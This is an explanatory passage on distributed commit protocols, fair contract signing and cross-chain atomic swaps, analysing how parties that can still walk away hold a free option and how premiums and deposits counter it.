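This works only if the network never fails and reliably reports which sites have crashed, as Skeen assumes. Suppose that site 2 is ready to commit, site 3 is still waiting, and the coordinator crashes just as the connection between sites 2 and 3 breaks. Each treats the other as crashed, so site 2 commits and site 3 aborts, the outcome the protocol was meant to prevent. Raynal and Singhal point out that three-phase protocols rely on known limits on how long messages and computations take. Without such limits, a site can't tell a slow site from a crashed one.

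Gray and Lamport's own protocol, Paxos Commit, avoids those limits in keeping the sites consistent. It replaces the single coordinator with 2F + 1 coordinators and can reach a decision as long as F + 1 are working, so three coordinators can tolerate one failure and five can tolerate two. Each site's vote goes to the coordinators and counts once a majority has recorded it. One coordinator acts as leader. If the leader fails, its successor queries a majority for the votes they have recorded. Any two majorities share at least one member, so the successor finds any vote that may already have counted and has to keep it. If a site never votes, the leader can record an abort for it. Two leaders may be active at once by mistake, which can delay the decision but can't lead to conflicting decisions.

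Paxos Commit's extra safety requires fairly few additional messages. For five sites and one tolerated failure, Gray and Lamport count 17 messages, compared with 12 for two-phase commit. With no tolerated failures (F = 0), Paxos Commit has one coordinator and is essentially two-phase commit.

Gray and Lamport allow for machines that stop and messages that get lost or arrive twice. They assume a failed machine never takes a wrong action, so their guarantee doesn't cover a coordinator that lies about the votes.

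### A coordinator with interests of its own

Two-phase commit is reasonable when one company owns all the machines, since the company gains nothing by having one machine keep another waiting. Engel and colleagues note that the protocol assumes good faith, meaning that sites report honestly whether they can go ahead and the coordinator does the same with their votes. That assumption would also be reasonable for AI agents that all work for one owner, but agents with different owners may have reasons to act in bad faith.

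Suppose three software agents arrange a trip. One buys for a traveller, one sells a hotel room for 200 coins, and one sells an airline seat for 300. The traveller values the whole trip at 560 and either half alone at nothing, so the buyer gains 60. The hotel spends 50 on a guest and gains 150. The airline spends 220 on a passenger and gains 80. The buyer also acts as coordinator, which fits Gray and Lamport's observation that the coordinator typically runs on the same machine as the party that starts the transaction.

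At noon, another guest offers the hotel 190 coins for the room, which would give the hotel a gain of 140. The hotel's exposure to the buyer is therefore 150 − 140 = 10. The hotel then votes yes and turns the guest away, which raises its exposure to 150. The airline, which has no other customer, also votes yes and has an exposure of 80.

The buyer now holds every yes vote and can simply wait. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival package for 440 coins will appear by six o'clock. The buyer would gain 120 from that package, so waiting is worth

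½ × 120 + ½ × 60 = 90,

compared with 60 for committing at noon. The delay earns the buyer 30 coins on average. It costs the hotel 75 and the airline 40, because each has an even chance of losing its sale. The buyer has a free option, meaning the right to complete or abandon a deal after seeing new information, without paying for that right.

If the rival package does appear, the buyer can also demand lower prices in return for committing. It gains 120 by aborting and 60 by committing, so its threat to abort is credible. The hotel and the airline must together cut their prices by at least 60 to keep the booking, and would cut them by up to 230. If the package does not appear, the buyer would lose 60 by aborting, so the threat is not credible, but the sellers may not know that. The buyer can also tell the hotel that the airline has voted no and that a cheaper room might save the trip. The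 hotel cannot check this, because in two-phase commit it sees only the coordinator's messages.

A neutral booking platform would have no use for the rival package, but it might still abuse its position by threatening to abort the booking. The threat would be credible if the platform earned nothing from completed bookings, because it would lose no money by aborting. A fee of 5 coins for each completed booking would give the platform a reason to commit, but the fee would not be enough if a competing hotel offered 20 coins to make the booking fail.

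Fault tolerance removes part of this power. Suppose the three agents use Paxos Commit with five honest coordinators, none of which belongs to the buyer. Once a majority has recorded a yes vote from every participant, no leader can abort the transaction or keep the result secret for long. But the buyer is a participant, so it can hold back its own vote until it has seen the others. The buyer looks like a slow machine to the coordinators, so they wait until the timeout and then record an abort on its behalf.

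The buyer still has its free option, which now lasts until the timeout. Adding coordinators would not change this, and neither would a protocol that tolerates lying coordinators, because the buyer breaks no rule by voting late or voting no. A commit protocol has to allow a no vote, and nobody can check whether a party voted no because its disk was full or because it had a better offer.

### Deals among parties that nobody can control

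In *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce*, Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira (2019) assume that any number of parties may break the protocol, for profit or for no reason. They call trade under these conditions adversarial commerce. Their main example is a ticket broker, Alice. Bob will sell two theatre tickets for 100 coins, and Carol will pay 101 for them. One blockchain records who owns the tickets and another records who owns the coins. Alice wants to connect the two sales and keep 1 coin, without being left with tickets she can't sell.

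Bob puts his tickets into an escrow contract on the ticket blockchain, and Carol puts her coins into one on the coin blockchain. The parties then record provisional transfers: the tickets go from Bob to Alice to Carol, and the coins go from Carol to Alice to Bob, less Alice's commission. Each party checks what it is about to receive. Carol, for example, checks that the seats are the ones she agreed to buy. Finally, all three vote. If every vote arrives in time, the provisional transfers become permanent. Otherwise, the contracts return everything to its original owner.

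This looks much like two-phase commit, with escrow in place of locked records. But Herlihy and colleagues argue that no protocol can guarantee an all-or-nothing result when parties may do as they like. They give a variant in which Alice exchanges two currencies for Bob and Carol, paying out of her own stock to speed things up. A virus infects Alice's computer, and she stops communicating with Bob but carries on normally with Carol. Bob's escrow expires and he gets his money back, while Carol's exchange goes through. Neither of them loses anything, and Alice, who broke the protocol, bears the cost.

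Herlihy and colleagues therefore replace the all-or-nothing rule with three weaker guarantees:

- **Safety:** every party that follows the protocol ends up with a result it finds acceptable. Completing the whole deal and exchanging nothing are always acceptable, and a party may decide to accept other results too.
- **Weak liveness:** no asset of a party that follows the protocol stays in escrow forever.
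- **Strong liveness:** if everyone follows the protocol and is willing to go ahead, the whole deal goes through. No protocol can promise this while messages may take arbitrarily long.

As in the processing deal, a party that gets its assets back can still be worse off. If a buyer aborted at six o'clock, a hotel in such a deal would get its room back but would have lost the business of the guest it had turned away. That result would still be acceptable under the protocol.

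The first of their two protocols uses timeouts, which are hard to set. Suppose each escrow contract has a fixed deadline for Alice's vote, and a party may need up to time Δ to notice a vote on one blockchain and copy it to the other. Alice might vote on the coin blockchain at the last moment, which would release Carol's money. Carol would then need another Δ to copy the vote to the ticket blockchain and claim the tickets, so the ticket deadline has to be later than the coin deadline. But Alice might instead vote on the ticket blockchain at the last moment, and Bob would then need the extra time on the coin blockchain, so the coin deadline would also have to be later than the ticket deadline, which is impossible.

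The solution is to give a vote more time each time a party forwards it. Each party that forwards a vote adds its signature, and a vote with k signatures is valid if it arrives within kΔ of the start of voting. A party that sees a vote at the last moment therefore has one more Δ to sign and forward it. With N parties, a contract that is missing a vote after NΔ returns the assets.

Timeouts thus guarantee that Bob and Carol get their property back, but only if Δ is long enough. If it is too short, an attacker can knock Alice and Carol offline until the deadlines pass, and Bob can end up with both the tickets and the coins. Herlihy and colleagues therefore suggest a Δ of hours or days for deals that take minutes or hours. A long Δ doesn't slow down an honest deal, because the contracts pay out as soon as all the votes are in, but it gives a dishonest party more time to stall.

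Suppose Δ is six hours. Alice can watch the market for up to six hours after voting opens before she has to vote. If she never votes, the tickets and the 101 coins stay locked for 18 hours. Alice has put nothing into escrow, so walking away costs her only her commission of 1 coin. A competing ticket seller could pay her 2 coins to let the deal fail, and she would come out ahead. Herlihy and colleagues mention one possible deterrent, a small deposit that a party loses if it is the first to make the deal fail.

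Their second protocol has no fixed deadlines. The parties record their votes on one shared ledger, and the deal goes through if every vote to commit appears there before any vote to abort. A party that has voted to commit can change its mind by voting to abort, so it isn't stuck as a site in two-phase commit would be. Alice can keep Bob and Carol waiting only as long as they are willing to wait. An attack that knocks the ledger offline locks up the assets until the attack ends, but nobody loses them permanently.

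The drawback is that everyone depends on the same ledger. Herlihy and colleagues sketch a proof that any protocol which tolerates unpredictable delays must rely on a shared ledger in this way. At some point, one possible step would commit the deal and another would abort it. If those steps could happen on different ledgers, nobody could tell which came first. The ledger's operators can also ignore the votes for a particular deal until it fails, which gives them some of the power the coordinator had in two-phase commit.

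### Why signing a contract needs a third party

Cryptographers met the same problem in a simpler setting, where two parties want to exchange signatures on a contract over a network. The exchange is fair if both end up with a signed contract or neither does. Because the parties can't sign at the same table, as they could with a paper contract, one of them has to send its signature first.

Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, report a result by Even and Yacobi that rules out the obvious protocols. In these protocols, the recipient can compute none of the other party's signature before a certain message arrives and all of it afterwards. Because messages arrive one at a time, one party will have the other's complete signature first and can stop before completing its own.

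Even and colleagues avoid this problem by having the parties release their secrets bit by bit. If one party stops early, both need roughly the same amount of computing to work out the rest, though the party one bit behind needs about twice as long. That difference matters little if the parties have similar computers, as the protocol assumes. But a company with a data centre could stop early and finish the calculation long before a customer with a laptop. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie add in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing* that if the messages stop, a signer can't tell whether the other has given up or is still working towards a valid contract.

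Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) prove that no protocol can guarantee exact fairness without a participant that everyone trusts beforehand, even when all messages arrive within a known time. Better protection against crashes does not replace that trust. *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* (Orzan and Torabi Dashti, 2008) compares fair exchange with consensus, the task of getting machines to agree on a value when some may crash. It shows that each problem can be solved with some crash-detection tools that are not enough to solve the other.

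In the simplest solution, both parties send their items to a trusted third party, which checks them and passes them on. This check can be a weak point. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner consider a third party that lets each side supply a program to test the item it will receive. A dishonest buyer could supply a program that secretly sends the buyer a copy of the goods and reports that they are faulty. The exchange would fail, and the buyer would have the goods without paying for them.

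A third party that handles every exchange also costs money and can become a bottleneck. In an optimistic protocol, the parties deal with each other directly and call on the third party only if something goes wrong. The third party must then be able to repair a half-finished exchange. Pagnia and colleagues list three ways to do this: produce the missing item, cancel the item already delivered, or pay compensation. Signatures suit the first method, because a signer can give the third party the power to complete its signature later. Neither of the first two methods suits a night of computing. If B has run A's job and A refuses to pay, nobody can return the computing time, so B can only hope for compensation.

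### What a patient signer gives away

Suppose that A and B sign a contract for the processing deal, at 100 coins, instead of using escrow. In the optimistic protocol of Garay and colleagues, they exchange four messages:

1. A sends B a promise to sign.
2. B sends A a promise to sign.
3. A sends its real signature.
4. B sends its real signature.

If B doesn't answer the first message, A can ask the third party to abort. If A stops responding after the second message, B can send the third party A's promise and its own signature, and the third party will turn the promise into a valid signature. A can do the same with B's promise if the fourth message doesn't arrive. The third party acts on whichever request reaches it first, and later requests get the same result. A can't cheat by sending its real signature and then asking for an abort, because two real signatures override an abort.

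The protocol is fair, but after the second message A holds B's promise and can either complete the contract or have the third party abort it by claiming that B never answered. B can end the uncertainty by going to the third party at once. But if B does that every time, the protocol is no longer optimistic, because every contract then involves the third party. So B waits for a while. If another seller offers A the same night for 94 coins in the meantime, A can abort and gain 16 instead of 10. B then loses its gain of 5 and may have turned away other customers.

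Changing the messages cannot prevent this. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, proves that in every fair, optimistic and timely protocol, a signer who waits for the other before calling the third party will at some point give the other full control over whether the contract takes effect. A protocol is timely if neither party can be left waiting forever.

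The proof follows a normal run of the protocol. At the start, A has no way to get B's signature. Then B sends a message that first gives A a chance of getting it. Just before that message, A must have had a way to end the exchange without B's help, since the protocol is timely. A could not yet get B's signature, so it must have been able to end the exchange without a contract. A still has that option after the message arrives, because it can act as if the message had never arrived. Since B is patient and will continue normally, A can also finish the exchange and get a contract, so it can now choose either outcome.

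The same argument applies if A is the patient one, so B can't protect itself by insisting on the other role. Chadha and colleagues give the example of a stockbroker who has agreed to sell shares to a customer. Once the customer has committed, the broker looks for someone to supply the shares at the same price or less. If nobody will, the broker tells the third party that the customer never replied. The longer customers are willing to wait, the more likely the broker is to profit. A patient signer could limit the damage by waiting only briefly, but would then have to call on the third party more often.

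### Hiding the advantage from outsiders

Garay and colleagues address a related danger. While A controls the outcome, it might show B's promise to a rival seller, C, and say, "I can have this night for 100 coins, so offer me a lower price." If the promise is an ordinary signed document, C can see that the offer is real, and A can use it to get a better deal. Garay and colleagues call a protocol abuse-free if neither signer can ever prove to an outsider that it has the power to complete or cancel the contract.

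Their solution is a promise that convinces only the person who receives it. In effect, B's promise to A proves that "either B made this promise or A did". A knows it didn't make the promise, so B must have. C can't rule out that A made it, so C learns nothing from it. The promise also contains an encrypted mark that shows which of them made it. If the third party has to complete the contract, it proves what the mark shows, and the promise becomes a signature that anyone can check.

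This does not reduce A's control over B, since A can still abort or threaten to abort unless B lowers its price. But the threat is credible only if A has a better alternative, and A will find it harder to get a better offer from C without proof of B's offer. Chadha and colleagues conclude that abuse-freeness is the most an optimistic protocol can offer, because the advantage is unavoidable. A could still tell C about B's promise, and C might believe it if A has a reputation for honesty.

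The protection also depends on the third party. *Finite-state analysis of two contract signing protocols* (2002) shows that a careless or corrupt third party can make the protocol of Garay and colleagues unfair or open to abuse. Garay and colleagues designed one version to expose such cheating, in which signatures completed by the third party look different from those completed by the signers. If one signer has an abort and the other has a contract that the third party completed, the third party must have cheated. But the 2002 analysis found that the victim may still be unable to hold the third party to account, because a corrupt third party can pass on a signer's own signature, which leaves no trace of its involvement. Dividing the third party's job among several arbiters is harder than adding coordinators in Paxos Commit. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) finds that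 arbiters who don't communicate with each other can't support a meaningful optimistic protocol.

Additional signers make the design much harder. In the two-party protocol, A can ask for an abort and B can't. With three signers, it is unclear whether the middle one should be able to. Garay and colleagues found that simple extensions of their protocol failed, and designed a new one in which signers exchange increasingly strong promises, the strongest of which can overturn an abort. In *Formal Analysis of Multi-Party Contract Signing*, Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov (2004) checked Garay and MacKenzie's later protocol for larger groups and found serious problems with fairness for four signers and a gap in abuse-freeness for three.

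Blockchain deals like those Herlihy and colleagues describe lack this secrecy, because anyone can see what the parties have put into escrow. If Carol puts 101 coins into escrow for a pair of tickets, Alice doesn't have to prove to a competing seller that she has a committed buyer, because the seller can see the escrowed coins.

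## Atomic swaps: the free option of the party who can still walk away

In the ticket deal, the parties voted on whether to go ahead. Two traders exchanging assets held on different blockchains can use a simpler protocol, because one of them can hold a secret that unlocks both assets. In this protocol, called an atomic swap, either both transfers happen or neither does.

### The hashed timelock contract

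Most atomic swaps use a pair of hashed timelock contracts (HTLCs). These rely on a hash function H, which turns a secret s into a code h = H(s) from which nobody can feasibly recover s. Alice can therefore publish h without revealing s, and anyone who later sees s can check that it matches h.

An HTLC holds an asset under two rules. The hashlock releases the asset to a named recipient who presents the secret. The timelock lets the original owner take the asset back if the recipient has not done so by a deadline.

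Suppose Alice wants to buy one token from Bob for 100 coins. Han, Lin and Yu (2019), in *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps*, give the usual deadlines as 48 hours for the party that starts and 24 hours for the other. If Alice starts at noon on Monday, the swap goes like this:

1. Alice picks a random secret, computes its hash, and locks 100 coins in a contract on the coin blockchain. Bob can claim them with the secret until noon on Wednesday. After that, Alice can take them back.
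2. Bob checks Alice's contract, copies the hash, and locks his token in a contract on the token blockchain. Alice can claim it with the secret until noon on Tuesday. After that, Bob can take it back.
3. Alice presents the secret and receives the token, which makes the secret public.
4. Bob copies the secret to the coin blockchain and receives the 100 coins.

If Alice never presents the secret, Bob gets his token back on Tuesday and Alice gets her coins back on Wednesday.

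| Stage | Whose assets are locked | Who decides what happens next | That party's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | Alice's | Bob | Lock the token, wait, or walk away |
| After step 2 | Alice's and Bob's | Alice | Present the secret, wait, or let the swap expire |
| After step 3 | Alice's | Bob | Claim the coins, or lose both assets |

Alice has to lock first because she knows the secret. If Bob locked first, she could take his token without putting up any coins.

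The deadlines have to differ as well. If both contracts expired at noon on Tuesday, Alice could claim the token at 11:59 and leave Bob no time to claim the coins. Giving Alice's contract the later deadline leaves Bob a full day to copy the secret, which is more than enough on most blockchains because they confirm a transaction within an hour. A fixed gap works here because only Alice can start the claims, so the secret always appears on the token blockchain first. It would fail in the ticket deal, where a vote could appear on either blockchain first. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) shows that fixed deadlines also fail in larger swaps if more than one party creates a secret.

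The gap protects Bob, but it keeps Alice's coins locked for the full 48 hours if he never locks his token. Bob still loses both assets if he misses Wednesday's deadline.

### A call option without a premium

Once Bob has locked his token, Alice can choose to buy it for 100 coins at any time until noon on Tuesday. Traders in financial markets buy and sell this right as an American call option, which lets the holder buy an asset at a fixed price on or before a given date. The holder normally pays the seller a premium for tying up the asset while the holder decides.

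A pseudonymous contributor to a developers' mailing list, ZmnSCPxj (2018), in *HTLCs as American Call Option*, showed how to build such an option from two HTLCs. The steps match those of a swap, except that the buyer pays for the option first. Han and colleagues then set out the full correspondence:

| American call option | Atomic swap |
|---|---|
| Buyer of the option | Alice |
| Seller of the option | Bob |
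| Fixed purchase price | 100 coins |
| Expiry date | Deadline on Bob's contract |
| Using the option | Presenting the secret |
| Premium | Zero |

A one-step example shows what Bob gives away. Suppose the token is worth 100 coins now and will be worth either 105 or 95 just before Tuesday's deadline. Option pricing uses risk-neutral probabilities, which make the token's average future price equal to its price today (leaving interest aside). Here they are one half each. If the price rises, Alice buys for 100 and gains 5. If it falls, she lets the swap expire. The option is therefore worth

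½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5 coins.

If Alice were bound to buy at 100, she would gain 5 or lose 5, which averages to zero. The 2.5 therefore comes entirely from her right to walk away.

The calculation doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the token's future price. An investor could borrow 47.5 coins, add 2.5, and buy half a token for 50. After repaying the loan, the investor would have 5 coins if the token rose and nothing if it fell, the same as Alice. So Alice's position costs 2.5 coins to buy in the market.

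Han and colleagues priced real assets with the Cox-Ross-Rubinstein model, which repeats this calculation over many small price steps; they used 36. Their price data covered May 2018 to May 2019 for eight pairs of cryptocurrencies, two stock indices and two pairs of national currencies. Their headline estimate of a fair premium is 2% to 3% of the asset's value for cryptocurrencies and about 0.3% for stocks and national currencies. In their detailed results for a one-day option, the cryptocurrency premiums are a little lower, at roughly 1% to 2.3%. These figures reflect how volatile those markets were at the time and would be different today.

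Alice's option isn't entirely free, since she pays transaction fees and can't use her coins while they are locked. Bob also has an option before he locks the token. If its price jumps to 105 while only Alice's coins are locked, he can sell it elsewhere. But Bob's option is worth less than Alice's because she decides last. If the price falls to 95 and Bob locks the token, hoping to sell it for 100, Alice can let the swap expire.

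People disagree about whether walking away is wrong. Han and colleagues argue that a currency exchange should give neither side a chance to change its mind. Engel and colleagues treat walking away as a legitimate choice that a party should pay for and that Alice could even sell to someone else.

### When prices stay still

Suppose swapping directly saves Alice and Bob 2 coins each compared with using an exchange. If the swap fails, Alice loses 1 coin and Bob loses half a coin to fees and idle money.

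While the token stays at 100, backward induction predicts that both will follow the protocol. Once the secret is public, Bob claims the coins, because otherwise he would lose everything. Alice therefore expects to gain 2 coins if she presents the secret and completes the swap, and to lose 1 if she lets it expire. Bob can foresee that she will present the secret, so he locks his token. Alice can foresee that he will lock it, so she starts the swap.

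*Game Theoretical Analysis of Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Belotti, Moretti and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is the only outcome in which each party chooses what is best for it at every point. Herlihy proves that no group of parties can gain by breaking the protocol together. The design works because the party receiving each asset triggers its final transfer. If Bob had to release the token himself after receiving the coins, he would keep it unless he faced a penalty greater than its value.

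Both proofs assume that each party still prefers the other's asset to its own when it has to act, and Herlihy sets aside the inconvenience of having assets locked. Suppose instead that the token falls to 95 after Bob locks it. Alice can buy one through an exchange for 97, or 98 including the cost of having her coins locked, so she lets the swap expire. If the token rises to 105 before Bob locks it, he can sell it through an exchange and keep 103, so he walks away.

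### When prices move

Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs*, work out when each side would quit. In their model, the token's price P follows a geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of random percentage changes:

ln(P at time t + τ ÷ P at time t) = (μ − σ²/2)τ + σ(W at time t + τ − W at time t).

Here μ is the average trend, σ is the volatility, and W is a random walk in continuous time. Each trader cares about the value of the asset it ends up with, discounted for waiting. If the swap succeeds, the model raises that value by a "success premium", which nobody pays; it represents the trader's wish for the other asset and for a reputation for keeping agreements. The default premium is 30%, and both traders know all these numbers.

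The model starts from Alice's last decision. She presents the secret only if the token's price is above a cut-off, which with the default settings works out as

cut-off = 0.963 × agreed price ÷ (1 + success premium).

The factor 0.963 reflects the price trend and the different waiting times. If the token starts at 2 coins and the traders agree on that price, Alice's cut-off is about 1.48. If the price is still 2 when Bob locks his token, it has about a 7% chance of being below the cut-off four hours later, when Alice decides whether to quit. Without the success premium, her cut-off would be about 1.93 and her chance of quitting about 45%.

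Bob locks his token only if its price is within a certain range. If the price is too high, he keeps the token. If it is too low, he doesn't lock it because he expects Alice to quit. Alice starts the swap only if the agreed price is between 1.5 and 2.5 coins. Above that range she would pay too much, and below it Bob would probably walk away.

Xu and colleagues define the success rate as the chance that the swap goes through once Alice has locked her coins. It is highest at an agreed price inside that range. Higher volatility and slower blockchains both reduce the best achievable success rate. If either trader's success premium is too small, the swap never starts.

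The model is better at showing what affects success than at predicting how many real swaps will fail. Its default volatility of 10% an hour, or about 49% a day, makes quitting look too common, because the largest one-day moves for the cryptocurrencies that Han and colleagues studied were between 8% and 25%. A success premium of 30% makes quitting look too rare, because few people would pay 30% extra to complete a routine currency trade.

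Xu and colleagues also assume that each trader acts immediately and that deadlines leave only enough time for confirmations. *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* uses a similar model with the usual 48-hour and 24-hour deadlines and lets both traders wait. With no waiting, swaps between two genuine traders succeed at least 90% of the time in two of its three settings and about 60% of the time in the third. The success rate drops as either trader waits longer. If Alice expects long enough delays, she is better off not starting.

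Two changes to the model make swaps more likely to succeed. In the first, both traders put up the same amount of collateral, and a trader who quits loses it to the other. Collateral of 0.1 coins each, or 5% of the token's starting price, lowers Alice's cut-off from 1.48 to about 1.40, so she completes the swap after larger price falls. This version is theoretical, because it needs a trusted service that can watch both blockchains. Later protocols use premiums and deposits in an attempt to avoid relying on such a service.

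In the second change, Bob decides how much of his token to lock after seeing the latest price. If the price has risen, he can lock less instead of walking away. This saves some swaps that would have failed at a fixed exchange rate, but it also lets Bob set new terms after Alice has locked her coins.

### Speculating

A party that can still walk away can use its position to speculate on the price, tie up the other side's money, or demand a better rate. Speculation is the best documented of the three.

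*The Problem with Free Options* (2019), by the cryptocurrency swap service Boltz, describes a bot that would agree a rate between bitcoin and litecoin, then wait for the market to move in its favour before completing the trade. A rise in litecoin's price that May made this especially profitable. Boltz found that its ordinary swaps had no working timeout and fixed that, but it kept losing funds. The remaining deadline of about ten Bitcoin blocks, or roughly 100 minutes, still gave the bot enough time. Boltz had also miscalculated its fees, so the option didn't cause all of its losses. Boltz didn't publish the total lost.

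Trades on Bisq, a marketplace where people trade cryptocurrencies directly, give weaker evidence. Community members told Xu and colleagues that 3% to 5% of trades fail and go to a human arbitrator, and that the share rises when prices are volatile. Speculators walking away would produce this pattern, but trades can also fail for other reasons.

An option can be valuable even if it lasts only seconds. *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (2025) studies a design for producing Ethereum blocks in which a proposer commits to a block before seeing its full contents, and the company that built the block reveals them moments later. If the price of Ethereum's currency moves against trades in the block, the builder can avoid the loss by withholding the contents, and the network misses a block.

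### Tying up the other side's money

*Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* distinguishes traders who want to swap at the right price from malicious ones who only want to lock up the other side's assets. The victim can't easily tell them apart, because both stop responding.

Bob can do this kind of griefing without locking anything, but Alice has to lock her own coins for 48 hours to tie up Bob's token for 24.

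Exchanges are especially vulnerable because they offer to trade with anyone. ZmnSCPxj describes the problem on the Lightning Network, which passes bitcoin payments through a chain of intermediaries using HTLCs. An intermediary can act as an exchange by converting bitcoin into another currency along the way. A trader can send a payment through the exchange to another account they control, then wait. If the rate improves, the trader claims the money. If not, the trader reports that the payment failed, which costs nothing and looks like an ordinary failure. Traders can therefore try this even when prices barely move, and such payments could tie up most of the exchange's money. A competitor could do the same just to stop the exchange from serving its customers.

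### Demanding a better rate

Suppose Alice has locked her coins and Bob threatens to walk away unless she pays 2 more coins. While the token is still worth 100, Alice can ignore him, as agent A could ignore agent B's first demand in the processing deal.

If the token has risen to 105, Bob's threat is credible, because he could sell the token elsewhere and keep 103. Alice would pay up to 108 to save the swap, since buying elsewhere would cost her 107 and having her coins locked would cost another 1. She would have paid up to 107 even without locking anything, so the lock adds only 1 coin to what Bob can demand. The rest comes from the price change and the cost of using an exchange. A party swapping widely traded assets usually has a good outside option, which limits extortion.

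Alice can make a credible demand if the token falls to 95 after Bob has locked it. She gains 2 coins by letting the swap expire, while Bob would end up with only 92.5 after selling elsewhere and paying for the delay. He would therefore give up as much as 7.5 of the 100 coins to save the swap. As in the processing deal, Bob would do best to put the extra money in escrow. He can lock it in another contract with the same hash, so that Alice gets it only by presenting the secret.

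Bob can also take more without making a threat. Suppose the price is still 100, but he locks 0.98 of a token instead of a whole one. Alice accepts, because she loses 2 coins that way and would lose 3 if she let the swap expire: the 2 she would have saved and the 1 that locking her coins cost her. Belotti and colleagues' game leaves out this move, because in it Bob can only follow the protocol or not.

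Alice can prevent this if her software reveals the secret only when Bob has locked the full amount, and Bob knows that it does. This works like agent A's known spending cap in the processing deal. But if the market price really has risen, a program that refuses every change also loses swaps that a small adjustment would have saved.

Boltz doesn't report any demand for a better rate. Its attacker could profit just by waiting, so it had little reason to negotiate.

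### Making the option smaller

A shorter deadline only partly solves the problem. Halving the deadline halves the cost of idle money, but the value of an option like Alice's grows roughly with the square root of the time she has to decide. Cutting the deadline from 24 hours to 100 minutes removes 93% of the time but leaves about a quarter of the option's value, which helps explain why Boltz's ten-block deadline didn't stop the bot. A very short deadline could also expire before a slow blockchain confirms an honest trader's claim.

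An exchange can instead widen the gap between its buying and selling prices enough to cover the value of the option. But if the option is worth 2.5% of the trade, honest customers pay that much more for a right they don't intend to use. ZmnSCPxj adds that a large enough price move would still make the option profitable.

Traders can also split the exchange into small pieces. Althea's *The free option problem* gives the example of replacing a trade of 100 grams of silver for 10 grams of gold with 100 trades of 1 gram for 0.1 gram. The party that can walk away then has an option on only 1% of the total at any moment. But if the price moves, that party can stop partway, leaving the other with an unfinished exchange.

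Some designs drop the locks and have the traders take turns sending small payments, so whoever has just paid risks losing that payment. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Ledger Swaps with Packetized Payments* (Dubovitskaya, Ackerer and Xu, 2021) studies a version with three payments. Alice sends half the asset, Bob pays the full price, and Alice sends the other half. If Bob cares only about money, he keeps the first half and never pays. Once Bob has paid, an Alice who cares only about money keeps the second half. The exchange therefore succeeds only if both are honest. If 90% of the traders on each side are honest, 19% of exchanges fail.

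Splitting a trade into more, smaller payments reduces what a dishonest trader can take but adds transaction fees. It doesn't work for an asset that can't be divided, such as the title to a car.

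## Premiums and deposits that make walking away costly

Collateral makes traders less likely to quit a swap, but the version Xu and colleagues modelled needs a trusted service. *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (Xue and Herlihy, 2021) describes a protocol that doesn't need one. Each trader deposits a premium, which compensates the other side for having its assets locked up for a swap that fails. If the swap goes through, both traders get their premiums back.

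### A hedged swap, step by step

Suppose again that Alice is buying one token from Bob for 100 coins. Let Alice's premium p_a be 3 coins and Bob's premium p_b be 4, counting all premiums in coins for simplicity. The protocol has six steps:

1. Alice deposits p_a + p_b = 7 coins on the token blockchain.
2. Bob deposits p_b = 4 coins on the coin blockchain.
3. Alice locks her 100 coins.
4. Bob locks his token.
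5. Alice presents the secret and receives the token and her deposit of 7.
6. Bob presents the same secret and receives the 100 coins and his deposit of 4.

Each deposit protects the owner of the asset on the same blockchain. If the owner locks the asset and the other trader doesn't claim it in time, the deposit goes to the owner. In every other case, it returns to the trader who made it.

| Who leaves, and when | Alice's deposit of 7 | Bob's deposit of 4 | Net payment |
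|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, before making his deposit | Back to Alice | None | None |
| Alice, before locking her coins | Back to Alice | Back to Bob | None |
| Bob, before locking his token | Back to Alice | To Alice | Bob pays Alice 4 |
| Alice, before presenting the secret | To Bob | To Alice | Alice pays Bob 3 |

Alice deposits more than Bob because a contract on one blockchain can't determine which of them walked away. The contract that holds Bob's 4 coins is on the coin blockchain and has no access to the token blockchain. It can detect only that Alice locked her coins and nobody claimed them, which is true both if Bob never locked his token and if Alice never revealed the secret. The contract therefore pays Bob's 4 coins to Alice in both cases. If Alice walked away, she owes Bob those 4 coins plus 3 in compensation, and her deposit of 7 covers both.

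### How large a premium has to be

Without premiums, Alice would let the swap expire if the token fell below 97, since she would lose 3 coins in exchange and locking costs by leaving. With a net penalty of 3 coins, she leaves only if the token falls below 94. Bob, without a premium, would walk away if the token rose above 102 before he locked it. A penalty of 4 coins raises that limit to 106.

The premium also weakens threats. If the token falls to 95, Alice would gain 2 coins by leaving without the premium, but with it she loses 1, so Bob can ignore a demand for a better rate. If she leaves anyway, he collects the 3-coin premium, which cuts his exposure from 7.5 to 4.5. If the token falls to 92, however, Alice's threat is credible even with the premium.

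Xue and Herlihy say they aim more to compensate honest parties than to deter dishonest ones. The two aims can require very different premiums. In *Grief-free Atomic Swaps* (2022), Nadahalli, Khabbazian and Wattenhofer set the premium as simple interest on the locked asset. At 10% a year, a day's interest on 100 coins is less than 0.03 coins. That may be fair payment for a day's delay, but it won't stop Alice from leaving when the token has lost 5 coins in value.

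Xue and Herlihy suggest estimating premiums with the option-pricing model that Han and colleagues used. But the buyer of an ordinary option pays for it whatever happens, while Alice pays only if she leaves. In the earlier example, where the token ends at either 105 or 95, a penalty of f coins (up to 5) reduces the value of Alice's option to

½ × 5 − ½ × f = 2.5 − f/2.

A penalty of 2.5, equal to the option's original value, removes only half of that value. The penalty must equal the full price fall, 5, to remove all of it.

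### Shrinking the first deposit

After the first step, Alice has locked 7 coins and Bob has locked nothing. If Bob leaves, Alice gets no compensation and has to wait for her refund. Xue and Herlihy suggest allowing about 12 hours for each step, so she would wait about 48 hours. They argue that no protocol can remove this risk completely, because whoever locks something first does so before anyone else has put up money to compensate them.

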